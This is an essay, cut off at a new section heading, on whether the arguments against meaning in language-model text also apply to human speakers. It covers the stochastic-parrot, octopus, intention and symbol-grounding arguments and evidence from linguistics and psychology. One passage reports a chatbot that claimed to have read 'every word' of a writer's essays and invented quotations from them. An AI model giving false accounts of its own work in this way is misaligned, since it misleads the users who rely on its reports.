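# Whether the arguments against meaning in language models also apply to human speakers

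## What it is for words to mean something, and how a language model produces them

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and most people read their answers as they read any other English, as sentences about things in the world. Some philosophers and linguists think the text means nothing, because the program only recombines words that people wrote, has never perceived what those words name, and intends nothing by them. But people also reuse phrases, talk about things they have never encountered, and say words they did not intend, so a standard that excludes machines might exclude human speakers too. Whether it does is a question in the philosophy of language, and much of the material for answering it predates language models.

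### The words, the speaker and sincerity

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts exactly those words. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, so it can't be wrong about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's message is wrong about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, so the message must be about Peano.

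Luke's message has several things that the trail lacks, and they are easy to confuse. His words have a sentence meaning, which is what words literally express in a language on an occasion, whoever produced them. Part of that is reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, as "Peano" stands for Peano. Luke also means that Peano proved the theorem, and philosophers call what he means by sending the words speaker meaning. He is sincere because he believes it. Someone who asks whether a chatbot means what it says could be asking about the words, about the chatbot as a speaker, or about its honesty.

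People often use meaningful words insincerely or without asserting anything. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch with no intention of turning up has still made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that a speech act is sincere only if the speaker is in the state of mind it expresses, and that an insincere promise is defective but still a promise. Liars therefore mean something by their words, or they couldn't mislead anyone. The entry also describes a person testing a microphone in a windowless room who says "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. The sentence is true, but the person has asserted nothing.

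A speaker can mean one thing while the words mean another to the person who receives them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who wants to remind a child about school but accidentally sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then carries out a medical test. The doctor did not mean that, but the nurse can fairly say that those were the instructions, and it would be odd to reply that the nurse had only imagined that the message meant something.

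Philosophers dispute what speaker meaning requires, but most accounts start from Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice set aside the sense in which spots mean measles. If the spots meant measles, the patient has measles, so "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" contradicts itself. Luke's message, by contrast, means that Peano proved the theorem even though he didn't. For Grice, this second kind of meaning comes from a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect an audience's thoughts by having the audience recognise that very intention. Leaving an umbrella by the door so that a housemate will guess it is raining doesn't qualify if the housemate isn't supposed to realise that the umbrella is a hint. Saying "it's raining" normally does, because the speaker relies on the housemate to recognise that the speaker is trying to tell them something.

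The comparison between machines and people concerns the meaning of the words and what the speaker means by them. It leaves out sincerity, because the question of whether a speaker is honest arises only if the speaker means something.

The distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them also applies to the picnic example. Luke and the ants differ in both respects, so that comparison alone can't show which difference matters. The microphone test falls between the two cases, because the sentence is meaningful but nobody is using it to tell anyone anything. A language model's output might fall there too. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Similarly, Stone and Stojnić discuss a chatbot that answers a question about Spain with "Madrid is the capital of Spain." They ask whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning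 and set aside whether the chatbot means it. To avoid begging the question, "word" here means a string of letters that may or may not mean anything.

Saying that the words mean something is also not a compliment. Stone and Stojnić retell an exchange from June 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. Its output included a claim to be reading "every word" and quotations that appear nowhere in the essays. The obvious complaint is that these statements were false, which they could be only if they meant something.

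### What makes "Madrid" refer to Madrid

"Madrid" is the name of a city in Spain, and that city is the name's reference. A name's reference affects whether a sentence containing it is true. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and "Seville is the capital of Spain" is false because the two names refer to different cities. Reference isn't the whole of meaning, since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same man, yet someone can believe that Superman can fly and deny that Clark Kent can. But nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference, which is why so much of the argument about machines is about names.

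Explaining why the letters "Madrid" stand for the Spanish city is much harder. There is also a town called Madrid in Iowa, and nothing in the six letters, or in an ant trail of the same shape, favours one place over the other. Something must connect a particular use of the name to a particular place. Metasemantics is the study of what makes that connection, and more generally of what gives words their meanings.

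The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares two questions about meaning to two questions about table manners. An anthropologist visiting a distant community could list which acts at the table count as polite and which as rude, then ask what about these people makes these their rules rather than some others. A dictionary is like the list, since it records what words mean. Metasemantics is the study of what gives words those meanings. The philosopher David Lewis made this distinction in 1970 and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

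The dispute about language models is almost entirely metasemantic. Both sides know what "Madrid" means in English, but they disagree about what a person or model that produces the word must have, or be connected to, for it to carry that meaning. Proposed requirements include having perceived the city, standing at the end of a chain of earlier uses that leads back to it, using the word as other people do, intending to refer, and understanding. Each proposal is first a claim about people, because people are the only clear case of something whose words refer.

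### How a language model writes

Suppose a model has the text "Madrid is the capital of" and has to continue it.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Dutch city Leiden, whose name becomes "Lei" and "den". One common method builds the list of tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list reaches a chosen size.

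Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, with some information about its position added. At this stage "capital" has the same vector whether the text is about cities, money or upper-case letters. The network, now nearly always a transformer, adjusts these vectors to fit the context. In a step called attention, it compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix in information from the other tokens. So "capital" can take on information from "Madrid", and its numbers shift towards those typical of cities. A further calculation then adjusts each vector separately. The network repeats both steps through many layers; even the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has twelve.

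The network uses the vector at the last position, here the one for "of", to compute a score for every token on its list. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities below are invented, but real output has the same form.

| Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Spain | 0.900 |
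| the | 0.050 |
| a | 0.020 |
| Spanish | 0.010 |
| Portugal | 0.002 |
| all other tokens together | 0.018 |

"Spain" is 450 times as probable as "Portugal", which corresponds to a gap of about 6.1 between their scores. The program draws one token according to these probabilities. "The" could begin a correct continuation, such as "the Community of Madrid", the region around the city, but the program will most likely draw "Spain". It then adds "Spain" to the text and runs the whole calculation again on "Madrid is the capital of Spain". If the full stop now has a probability of 0.6 (also an invented figure), the chance of getting "Spain" and a full stop from the original five words is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The process repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end.

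With these numbers, about one run in five hundred would produce the false statement that Madrid is the capital of Portugal, by exactly the same steps that produce the true one. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar point with the prompts "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The model completes the first with "Neil Armstrong" and the second with "the Shire" by the same operation, although one is about a real man and the other about a character in a novel. This description of the procedure leaves open whether the network encodes facts about Spain or the Moon while computing its probabilities.

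### Where the probabilities come from

The numbers inside the network, its parameters, start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a training program runs the network over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The text needs no labels, because the right answer at each point is the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process. SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, went through 11.2 trillion tokens this way.

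Together, the nudges do something like sorting words by the words that appear near them. Stone and Stojnić trace this process for "racket". Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of the word vary more or less at random. The nudges push the vectors one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby and another way when "din" and "banging" are, because this improves the predictions. Eventually the network has distinct patterns for the bat and the noise, without anyone having specified that English has two words spelled this way.

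Pretraining produces a model that continues text but doesn't yet answer questions, and Shanahan insists on distinguishing this model from the chat system around it. In the early systems he describes, the surrounding program quietly put a short, made-up conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was a helpful reply.

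Developers now get most of that behaviour through further training. They first train the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Then they often have people compare the model's answers, train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with that network. In some pipelines another AI model supplies the preferences. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can replace the raters, giving a reward of +1 if the answer is correct or the code works and −1 if not.

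After a model is trained with rewards from human raters or checking programs, its probabilities no longer estimate what public text contains. If "Spain" gets 0.9, part of the reason may be that raters or programs rewarded correct answers. This complicates a common description of language models. Shanahan wrote that asking a model a question really means asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, even after training on human ratings. He is right about the procedure, which still produces one token at a time.

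It also removes an easy answer to how the words get their meaning. When a sign at a railway station announces a delay, an engineer has decided which sentence to display for each state of the trains, and the sign's words plausibly get their meaning from that decision. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody has made such a decision for a chatbot. Its developers chose the training data, the penalties and the rewards, but not the sentence about Madrid or what it was to convey.

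### Images and tools

By late 2026 the leading systems take in images as well as text. A program cuts a photograph into patches, turns each patch into a vector and places these vectors in the same sequence as the tokens. If the photograph shows the Puerta del Sol, a square in Madrid, the probabilities for the next word after "This square is in" depend on the picture. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM", short for large language model, for such systems too, and specify which kind they mean where the difference matters.

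The systems also act through tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search for the weather in Madrid, and a surrounding program called a harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues. The next tokens depend on what the search returned. A harness can repeat this many times without a person stepping in, and developers train models specifically to use tools well.

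"Trained on text alone" therefore describes only part of the training of the systems most people now use. It is still accurate for many smaller models, and it was accurate for the models critics were discussing around 2020, when they began to argue that the text these models produce means nothing.

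## The arguments against meaning in machine text, and the step that extends them to people

Critics who began arguing around 2020 that language models produce meaningless text had several different reasons, which people who repeat the conclusion often confuse. Each reason is based on a property of the model that is supposed to rule out meaning. People share some of these properties but not others, so anyone who objects that an argument would also make human speech meaningless has to know which argument they are answering.

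### Four arguments

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the costs and harms of ever larger models by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, as when a program draws "Spain" with a probability of 0.9, and it reflects the fact that the model doesn't repeat its training data word for word. In an interview that Bender, Costello and colleagues published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), Bender said that the metaphor works better with the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, than with the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly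 have inner lives of some kind.

As an argument about meaning, this comes to:

1. A language model produces text only by recombining pieces of text that people wrote, according to how probably the pieces go together.
2. Text that something produces only in this way means nothing.
3. So the text that a language model produces means nothing.

Recombination is the property that allegedly rules out meaning. The numbered version of the argument omits the words "without any reference to meaning" because anyone who accepts them as part of the description of the model has already accepted the conclusion.

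A year earlier, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had given a different reason in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention that someone can use *e* to evoke. "Open the window!" is paired with the intention of getting someone to open a particular window, and understanding the sentence means recovering that intention from the words. They argue that a system that receives only expressions can't learn which intentions go with them, however many expressions it receives.

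They illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, each live alone on an island and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. O notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and perhaps treats them as interchangeable. But O has never seen the things the words name and, given a row of objects, couldn't pick out the one a word refers to. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

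This goes well for a while, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, which has a social purpose that any coherent reply will serve. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for and couldn't build the catapult. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may be content with the reply, but according to Bender and Koller only because A attributes meaning to it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if A survived. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

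The argument that people usually draw from the story runs:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Nothing can learn from form alone how words relate to things outside language.
3. If whatever produced a text has not learned that relation, the text means nothing.
4. So the text that a language model produces means nothing.

In this argument, the damaging property is having encountered only form. Bender and Koller argue for the first two premises, but the third is an extra step that their own story makes doubtful. When A reads "Cool idea, great job!", A works out the words' conventional English meaning. So the words seem to have had a sentence meaning all along, even though O doesn't understand them or mean anything by them.

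Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, contrary to the story's ending, but they aren't a clean counterexample because Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems trained on form alone. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code that includes tests stating what a program should return for a given input. Today's leading models work with images and tools, so they fall outside the first premise. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) doubt the claim even for pure text. They think that models do represent the world, though they have no firm view about what the octopus represents. They point out that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

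The third argument, also from the 2021 paper, is that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

1. Words mean something only if whoever produces them has a communicative intention.
2. A language model has no communicative intentions.
3. So the text that a language model produces means nothing.

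On this argument, machine text lacks meaning because it is produced without a communicative intention. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye have since defended their own argument from intention.

The last argument starts from the fact that the same pattern can fit many things. A model could learn from text that "red" is more like "orange" than like "yellow", and so on around the colour circle. If each word instead stood for the colour a quarter of the way round from its usual one, all the similarities would still hold, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which colour "red" refers to. Goldstein and Levinstein concede the general point that several networks of properties may share one structure, and that the structure then doesn't determine which of them a representation refers to.

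1. Everything a language model has to go on fits many different assignments of things to its words.
2. If nothing settles which assignment is correct, the words refer to nothing in particular.
3. So a language model's words refer to nothing in particular.

The property is that the symbols are open to endless interpretations.

### The step from machines to people

All four arguments depend on a general claim of the form "nothing with this property means anything". If some person's words have the property, the claim implies that those words mean nothing. This is the overgeneralisation objection, and there are three possible responses to it.

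One response is to accept that nobody's words mean anything. This is hard to state, since whoever states it seems to need their words to mean something. Another is to reject the general claim, because Luke's text message about Peano plainly does mean something. A third is to keep the spirit of the claim but revise it to say that people have the property too, but also have something machines lack, which gives their words meaning.

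A person who recombines phrases and means something by them would refute the claim that recombination rules out meaning, but wouldn't show that a chatbot's words mean anything. Similarly, a glider refutes the argument that bricks can't fly because nothing without an engine can fly, but bricks still can't fly. The ants' trail in the sand shares many properties with Luke's message, down to the shapes of the letters, but it would have no meaning even if someone gave a bad argument for that conclusion.

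The analogy also shows what a good revision looks like. Someone who believes that flight requires an engine can answer that gliders have wings, because there is an independent account of why wings matter. Likewise, a critic of machine meaning who answers that human speakers are people needs to explain which fact about people gives their words meaning, and why.

An argument against meaning in machine text extends to people only if people share the property it relies on, a condition that defenders of machines tend to overlook. Nobody learns a first language from text alone, so people in general haven't "encountered only form". Bender and Koller cite experiments in which infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. In another, toddlers of 18 to 20 months picked up a word from somebody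 who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. To turn the octopus argument on people, a defender has to go word by word and look at the things a speaker knows only from talk or reading. An argument based on recombination doesn't need this word-by-word check, because people recombine language in nearly everything they say.

### How much people recombine

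Speakers take almost all their words from other people. They contribute mostly the arrangement, and much of that is second-hand too. In *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle* (2000), the linguists Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren counted "prefabs", combinations of two or more words that native speakers prefer to an alternative that would otherwise have done equally well. English speakers say "a heavy smoker", for example, though "a weighty smoker" is just as grammatical. By their count, prefabs made up between 52 and 58 per cent of the language in their samples of spoken and written English.

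The figures vary widely because researchers disagree about what to count. Oppenheim (2000) had speakers practise a short speech and then deliver it, and found that between 48 and 80 per cent of the talk, 66 per cent on average, consisted of strings that were identical in both versions. This measure includes phrases that speakers had made up themselves the first time. Foster (2001) used a different procedure and arrived at 32 per cent. Still, none of the figures is small. The linguist Dwight Bolinger had already suggested in 1976 that speakers do at least as much remembering as putting together.

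People also learn from the statistics of form before they know what the forms mean. The classic experiment is *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), by the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport. They played infants two minutes of monotone synthesised speech, made of four invented three-syllable words such as "bidaku" and "golabu", in random order with no pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was how well one syllable predicted the next. Within a word, the next syllable was always the same, so "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word, any of the three other words could come next, so each possible next syllable had a probability of about one in three.

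The infants then heard single items over a loudspeaker, and the experimenters timed how long they kept listening. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to new combinations of the same syllables. A second experiment compared the words with strings made from the end of one word and the start of another, and the difference was similar (6.77 seconds for the words against 7.60 for the strings). The longer listening to unfamiliar items shows that the infants had picked out the words, which resembles pretraining on a tiny scale. But invented words such as "bidaku" meant nothing to them, and the experiment can't show how a child learns to connect a string of sounds with a thing such as a dog.

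A language model works by predicting what comes next, and many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar when people listen or read. In a well-known test, Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas (2005) had people read sentences such as one in which a boy goes out on a breezy day to fly "a kite" or, less predictably, "an airplane". A reader who already expects "kite" should find "an" slightly odd before seeing the noun. The electrical response over readers' scalps did vary with how expected the article was. When Mante Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment across nine laboratories with 334 participants, they again found the effect at the noun but not at the article.

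A newer line of evidence uses language models. The neuroscientist Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients while the patients listened to a half-hour podcast. Using word vectors from GPT-2, they could partly predict a patient's brain activity hundreds of milliseconds before a word began, which looks like the brain preparing for the word. Inés Schönmann and colleagues (2025) have challenged that reading. Neighbouring words in natural speech are correlated, so the brain's response to the current word already carries some information about the next one, whether or not the listener predicts anything. When they ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech, and on fixed word vectors that can't predict, they found the same apparent signs of prediction.

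It is fairly certain that people find expected words easier to process, but much less certain that they constantly guess the next word in advance. Neither finding would settle much about how people speak, because a listener can predict the end of a sentence even if the speaker didn't produce it by prediction.

### How much of a model's text is new

The other half of the comparison is how much models merely repeat their training data. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) built a set of tests called RAVEN to measure this. They cut model-generated text into runs of two words, three words and so on, and checked whether each run occurred in the training data. Since people also repeat short runs, the researchers did the same with human text that came from the same kind of source as the training data but was not part of it.

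The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text in short runs of words, but at least as novel in larger structures, such as the shape of whole sentences. However, the models sometimes copied passages of more than a thousand words. GPT-2, the largest model in the study, also produced new words and sentences that were usually well formed but fairly often made poor sense, for instance by contradicting themselves.

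William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar (2024) later ran a similar comparison on the Pythia models and found the opposite pattern. The models' text was more novel than human text in runs of up to four words and less novel in longer runs, and larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones. Ximing Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text could be rebuilt from snippets already on the web. Their index rises as less of the text can be rebuilt, and professional writers scored on average 66 per cent higher on it than language models.

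The findings of these studies differ on where models copy more than people do, but in all of them models write sequences that nobody wrote before. Critics can fairly say that people recombine less, or in smaller pieces. But that is a difference of degree, and novelty is a poor measure of meaning, since mourners understand a stock phrase like "I'm sorry for your loss" and a string of random letters is almost certainly new but means nothing.

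### Whether recombination rules out meaning

A visitor who offers a stock condolence is reusing a set phrase, but the words keep their ordinary meaning, and he means that he is sorry. So if the second premise of the recombination argument is that reused text means nothing, that premise is false.

A critic will object that the visitor doesn't only recombine, because he starts with something to get across and picks a phrase that conveys it. Psychologists mostly describe speaking this way. In the standard model, from Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), a speaker first forms a message, then finds words and grammar for it, and then pronounces them. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, a speaker can have the message without being able to find its form. A language model's procedure, as described so far, has no separate stage for settling what to say.

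This is the critics' best reply, and it changes their argument. The premise is now that text means nothing if whatever produced it recombined forms *without a message to convey*. A sentence passes this test only if it came from a message, however original or second-hand it is. This leaves the argument from intention, which needs separate evidence that the model has nothing to convey. Recombination is not that evidence, because the visitor's output recombines forms too.

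Goldstein and Levinstein think the way language models work tends to show that they do represent the world. They argue that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, just as understanding physics would help anyone predict the next word in a physics textbook. Their main case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Researchers can also edit those numbers to test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a move. When they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the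 model played those games just as well.

That is good evidence that the model does more than glue remembered snippets together, but it is weaker evidence about meaning. The moves in an Othello game completely determine the position on the board, so a system that tracks the position has found a pattern in the moves. The text about Madrid in a model's training data doesn't determine the facts about Madrid in the same way, because people write falsehoods and leave things out. Representing the board is also not the same as intending to tell anyone anything. Goldstein and Levinstein are themselves undecided about whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

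### Arguments from how a model was trained

Much of the force of "stochastic parrot" comes from how language models are trained. People say that a model learned to predict the next word and that this is all it does. In their overgeneralisation objection, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that human thought also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. They think the important question is what abilities a system develops through training.

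*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of argument more closely. It discusses whether models have mental states, which is a slightly different question from whether their words mean anything, but includes the intentions and understanding that the critics find missing. It divides arguments from a model's causal history into two groups. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary because the training already explains the behaviour. Others are meant to show that the training rules out a mental explanation because it lacked something that mental states require.

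An argument from superfluity has to show that the two explanations compete, which is harder than it looks. The firing of the visitor's neurons can explain why he said "I'm sorry for your loss", but nobody infers from this that he had no wish to console anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that anyone who argues this way must either accept the same reasoning for humans or explain why the explanations conflict only for the machine. Next-word prediction is also a very broad description. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is both a prediction task and an arithmetic task, so the fact that a model was trained on prediction doesn't show that it failed to learn arithmetic.

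Grzankowski and colleagues grant that the two explanations plausibly compete in some cases. A model trained on countless human descriptions of feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it has feelings, so there is less left for consciousness to explain. But the explanation from training would also have to be the better of the two, and they doubt that it generally is, because "it trained to predict the next word" fits anything a model might write and so predicts very little. The same worry still applies to a model that writes "What I meant was". Its training data are full of people explaining what they meant, so the phrase is poor evidence that the model meant anything.

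The passage about intent in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is an argument from exclusion. It infers from what the training lacked that the model can't have intentions or model a reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might learn to represent people's intentions in the course of predicting what they write. They think this is especially plausible for models later trained on human ratings, because the reward then depends on an estimate of what people prefer. In their view, the critics would have to prove that this hasn't happened inside the network, and also that the kind of history the model lacks is necessary in the first place. Both demands are fair. But modelling a reader's preferences falls short of intending to tell the reader something, and showing that the critics haven't proved their case leaves open whether models have intentions.

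### Bender's answer to "people are parrots too"

The comparison with people became a slogan almost as soon as chatbots became popular. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" four days after ChatGPT's release. Bender told Weil that people who say such things are so eager to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024), Bender writes that she is often asked "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and has decided not to have conversations with people who won't take her humanity as a starting point.

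This is a reasonable response to Altman, since his tweet lowers people to the level that the critics assign to the machine. But it does not address the overgeneralisation objection, which depends on the assumption that people do understand things. Goldstein and Levinstein start from that assumption and conclude that an argument which implies otherwise must have gone wrong somewhere.

Bender has also answered the point directly, telling the radio station WHYY in *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do learn phrases from one another and reuse them, but they do it because the phrases are meaningful to them, and with communicative intent. When an interviewer in *Unsafe AI for Education* passed on a colleague's joke that he too thinks one word after another, she replied that people who know a language always experience the form together with some hypothesis about what the speaker was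 trying to convey, whereas the model gets only the form.

Her reply to WHYY relies on intention, and her reply in the interview relies on the claim that the model has encountered only form. Neither uses recombination to distinguish people from the model. So the recombination argument isn't a separate reason to think that machine text is meaningless, even on the account of the person who made it famous. It describes the machine vividly but depends on the other arguments for its force.

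Goldstein and Levinstein mention in passing a case that challenges those arguments, in which somebody who knows no French reads French sentences aloud phonetically. The phrases aren't meaningful to her, and she isn't trying to tell anyone what they say. Yet if she reads "Madrid est la capitale de l'Espagne", a French listener hears a true sentence. The critic can say that she is only passing on words that some French speaker composed and meant. That seems right, but it implies that parroted sentences can have meaning. A critic who gives this reply should therefore worry less about the passages a model copies than about the ones it doesn't, because many of a model's sentences have no earlier author who meant them.

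## Speaking about things one has never perceived

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story couldn't pick out a coconut because it had never seen one. A common argument against meaning in language models generalises from this, holding that a word means something only if the speaker has perceived the thing it names. The argument is much older than computers, and it is easy to test on people, since everyone talks about things they have never seen, heard or touched.

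### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the best-known version of this complaint in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition the learner looks up leads only to more characters. An English speaker might eventually work out the meanings, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they already know a language and a good deal about the world. So Harnad added a harder case, in which the learner has no first language. That learner seems to have no way to learn what any of the characters mean, and Harnad thought that computers which manipulate symbols by rule were in the same position.

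Grounding is whatever connects symbols to things outside the symbol system. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have this connection without a person outside the system interpreting them. Harnad's answer was that the system would need to store sensory impressions of things and learn to pick out the features that sort them into kinds. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" can be grounded by the description "a horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one.

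As the zebra example shows, Harnad never thought that each word needs its own contact with the world. He repeated this in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big". It is useless to someone who knows neither word, but someone who learned "big" by handling big things can learn "large" from its definition. Harnad and his colleagues found that the smallest set of words from which a person could learn the rest of a real dictionary through definitions alone contains around 1,000 words. People needn't all start from the same 1,000, and they probably learn more than the minimum directly.

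Arguments about machines often shift between two claims. The first is that a word means something only to a speaker who has perceived what it names. The second is that a speaker must have learned a basic vocabulary through the senses but can learn the rest through language. The argument that a model's word "banana" is meaningless because the model has never tasted a banana relies on the first claim.

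### What people blind from birth know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought colour words proved the point. In a 1690 passage that *Aligning sensations* reprints, a studious blind man questions his books and friends about colours, finally boasts that he knows what scarlet is, and explains that it is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke accepted that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow, but thought they might take the word to describe how marigolds feel.

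The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied blind children in *Language and Experience* (1985). One child, Kelli, used "look" to describe her own exploring by touch, so when someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still. At four, she understood that colours belong to physical objects, not to things like thoughts, and that only eyes can perceive them. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

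Blind adults know much more than this, but their knowledge is uneven. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people. Participants got cards with animal names in Braille or print and ordered them by size and by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

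The groups agreed on a great deal, but they agreed much less about colour. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted ones. To compare the piles, the researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals together, then calculated the rank correlation between the two groups' counts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile and the pig and flamingo in a pink one, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

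Colour was also the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied from person to person. If blind people learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the odd shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants picked the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. About a third of the blind group thought elephants had fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, which is true, but the scales are too fine to see easily, and three quarters of the sighted group said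 skin.

Locke would have offered a different explanation, that blind people know shape through touch and so can use a description of it, but have no experience to connect with the word "white". Kim and her colleagues concede that their data can't fully rule this out. Or perhaps sighted people rarely mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in a published reply that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn which colours animals usually have.

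*Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Bedny and others, 2021) returned to colour with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. The blind participants were again less likely to give the usual colour, such as yellow for a banana or red for a stop sign, but they reasoned about colour as well as the sighted participants did. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars. They could also explain that a banana's colour comes from the kind of fruit it is and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, while a buyer can choose a car in any colour. The groups made similar judgements about invented objects, which nobody could have told them about. They therefore differed more in their knowledge of colour facts than in their understanding of colour. Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) that the study was aimed at the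 old intuition that a blind person could pick up colour facts but miss any deeper understanding.

A blind participant who answers that elephants have fur is wrong about elephants, just as Luke's message was wrong about Peano. So "elephant" refers to elephants when she uses it, even if she has never been near one. Colour words work the same way. A blind shopper who asks for a red shirt and gets a green one can fairly complain, though she has no idea what either looks like. A follower of Locke can insist that she doesn't know how red looks. That limits what she understands about red, but it doesn't make her request meaningless.

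### Words that nobody learned by perceiving the thing

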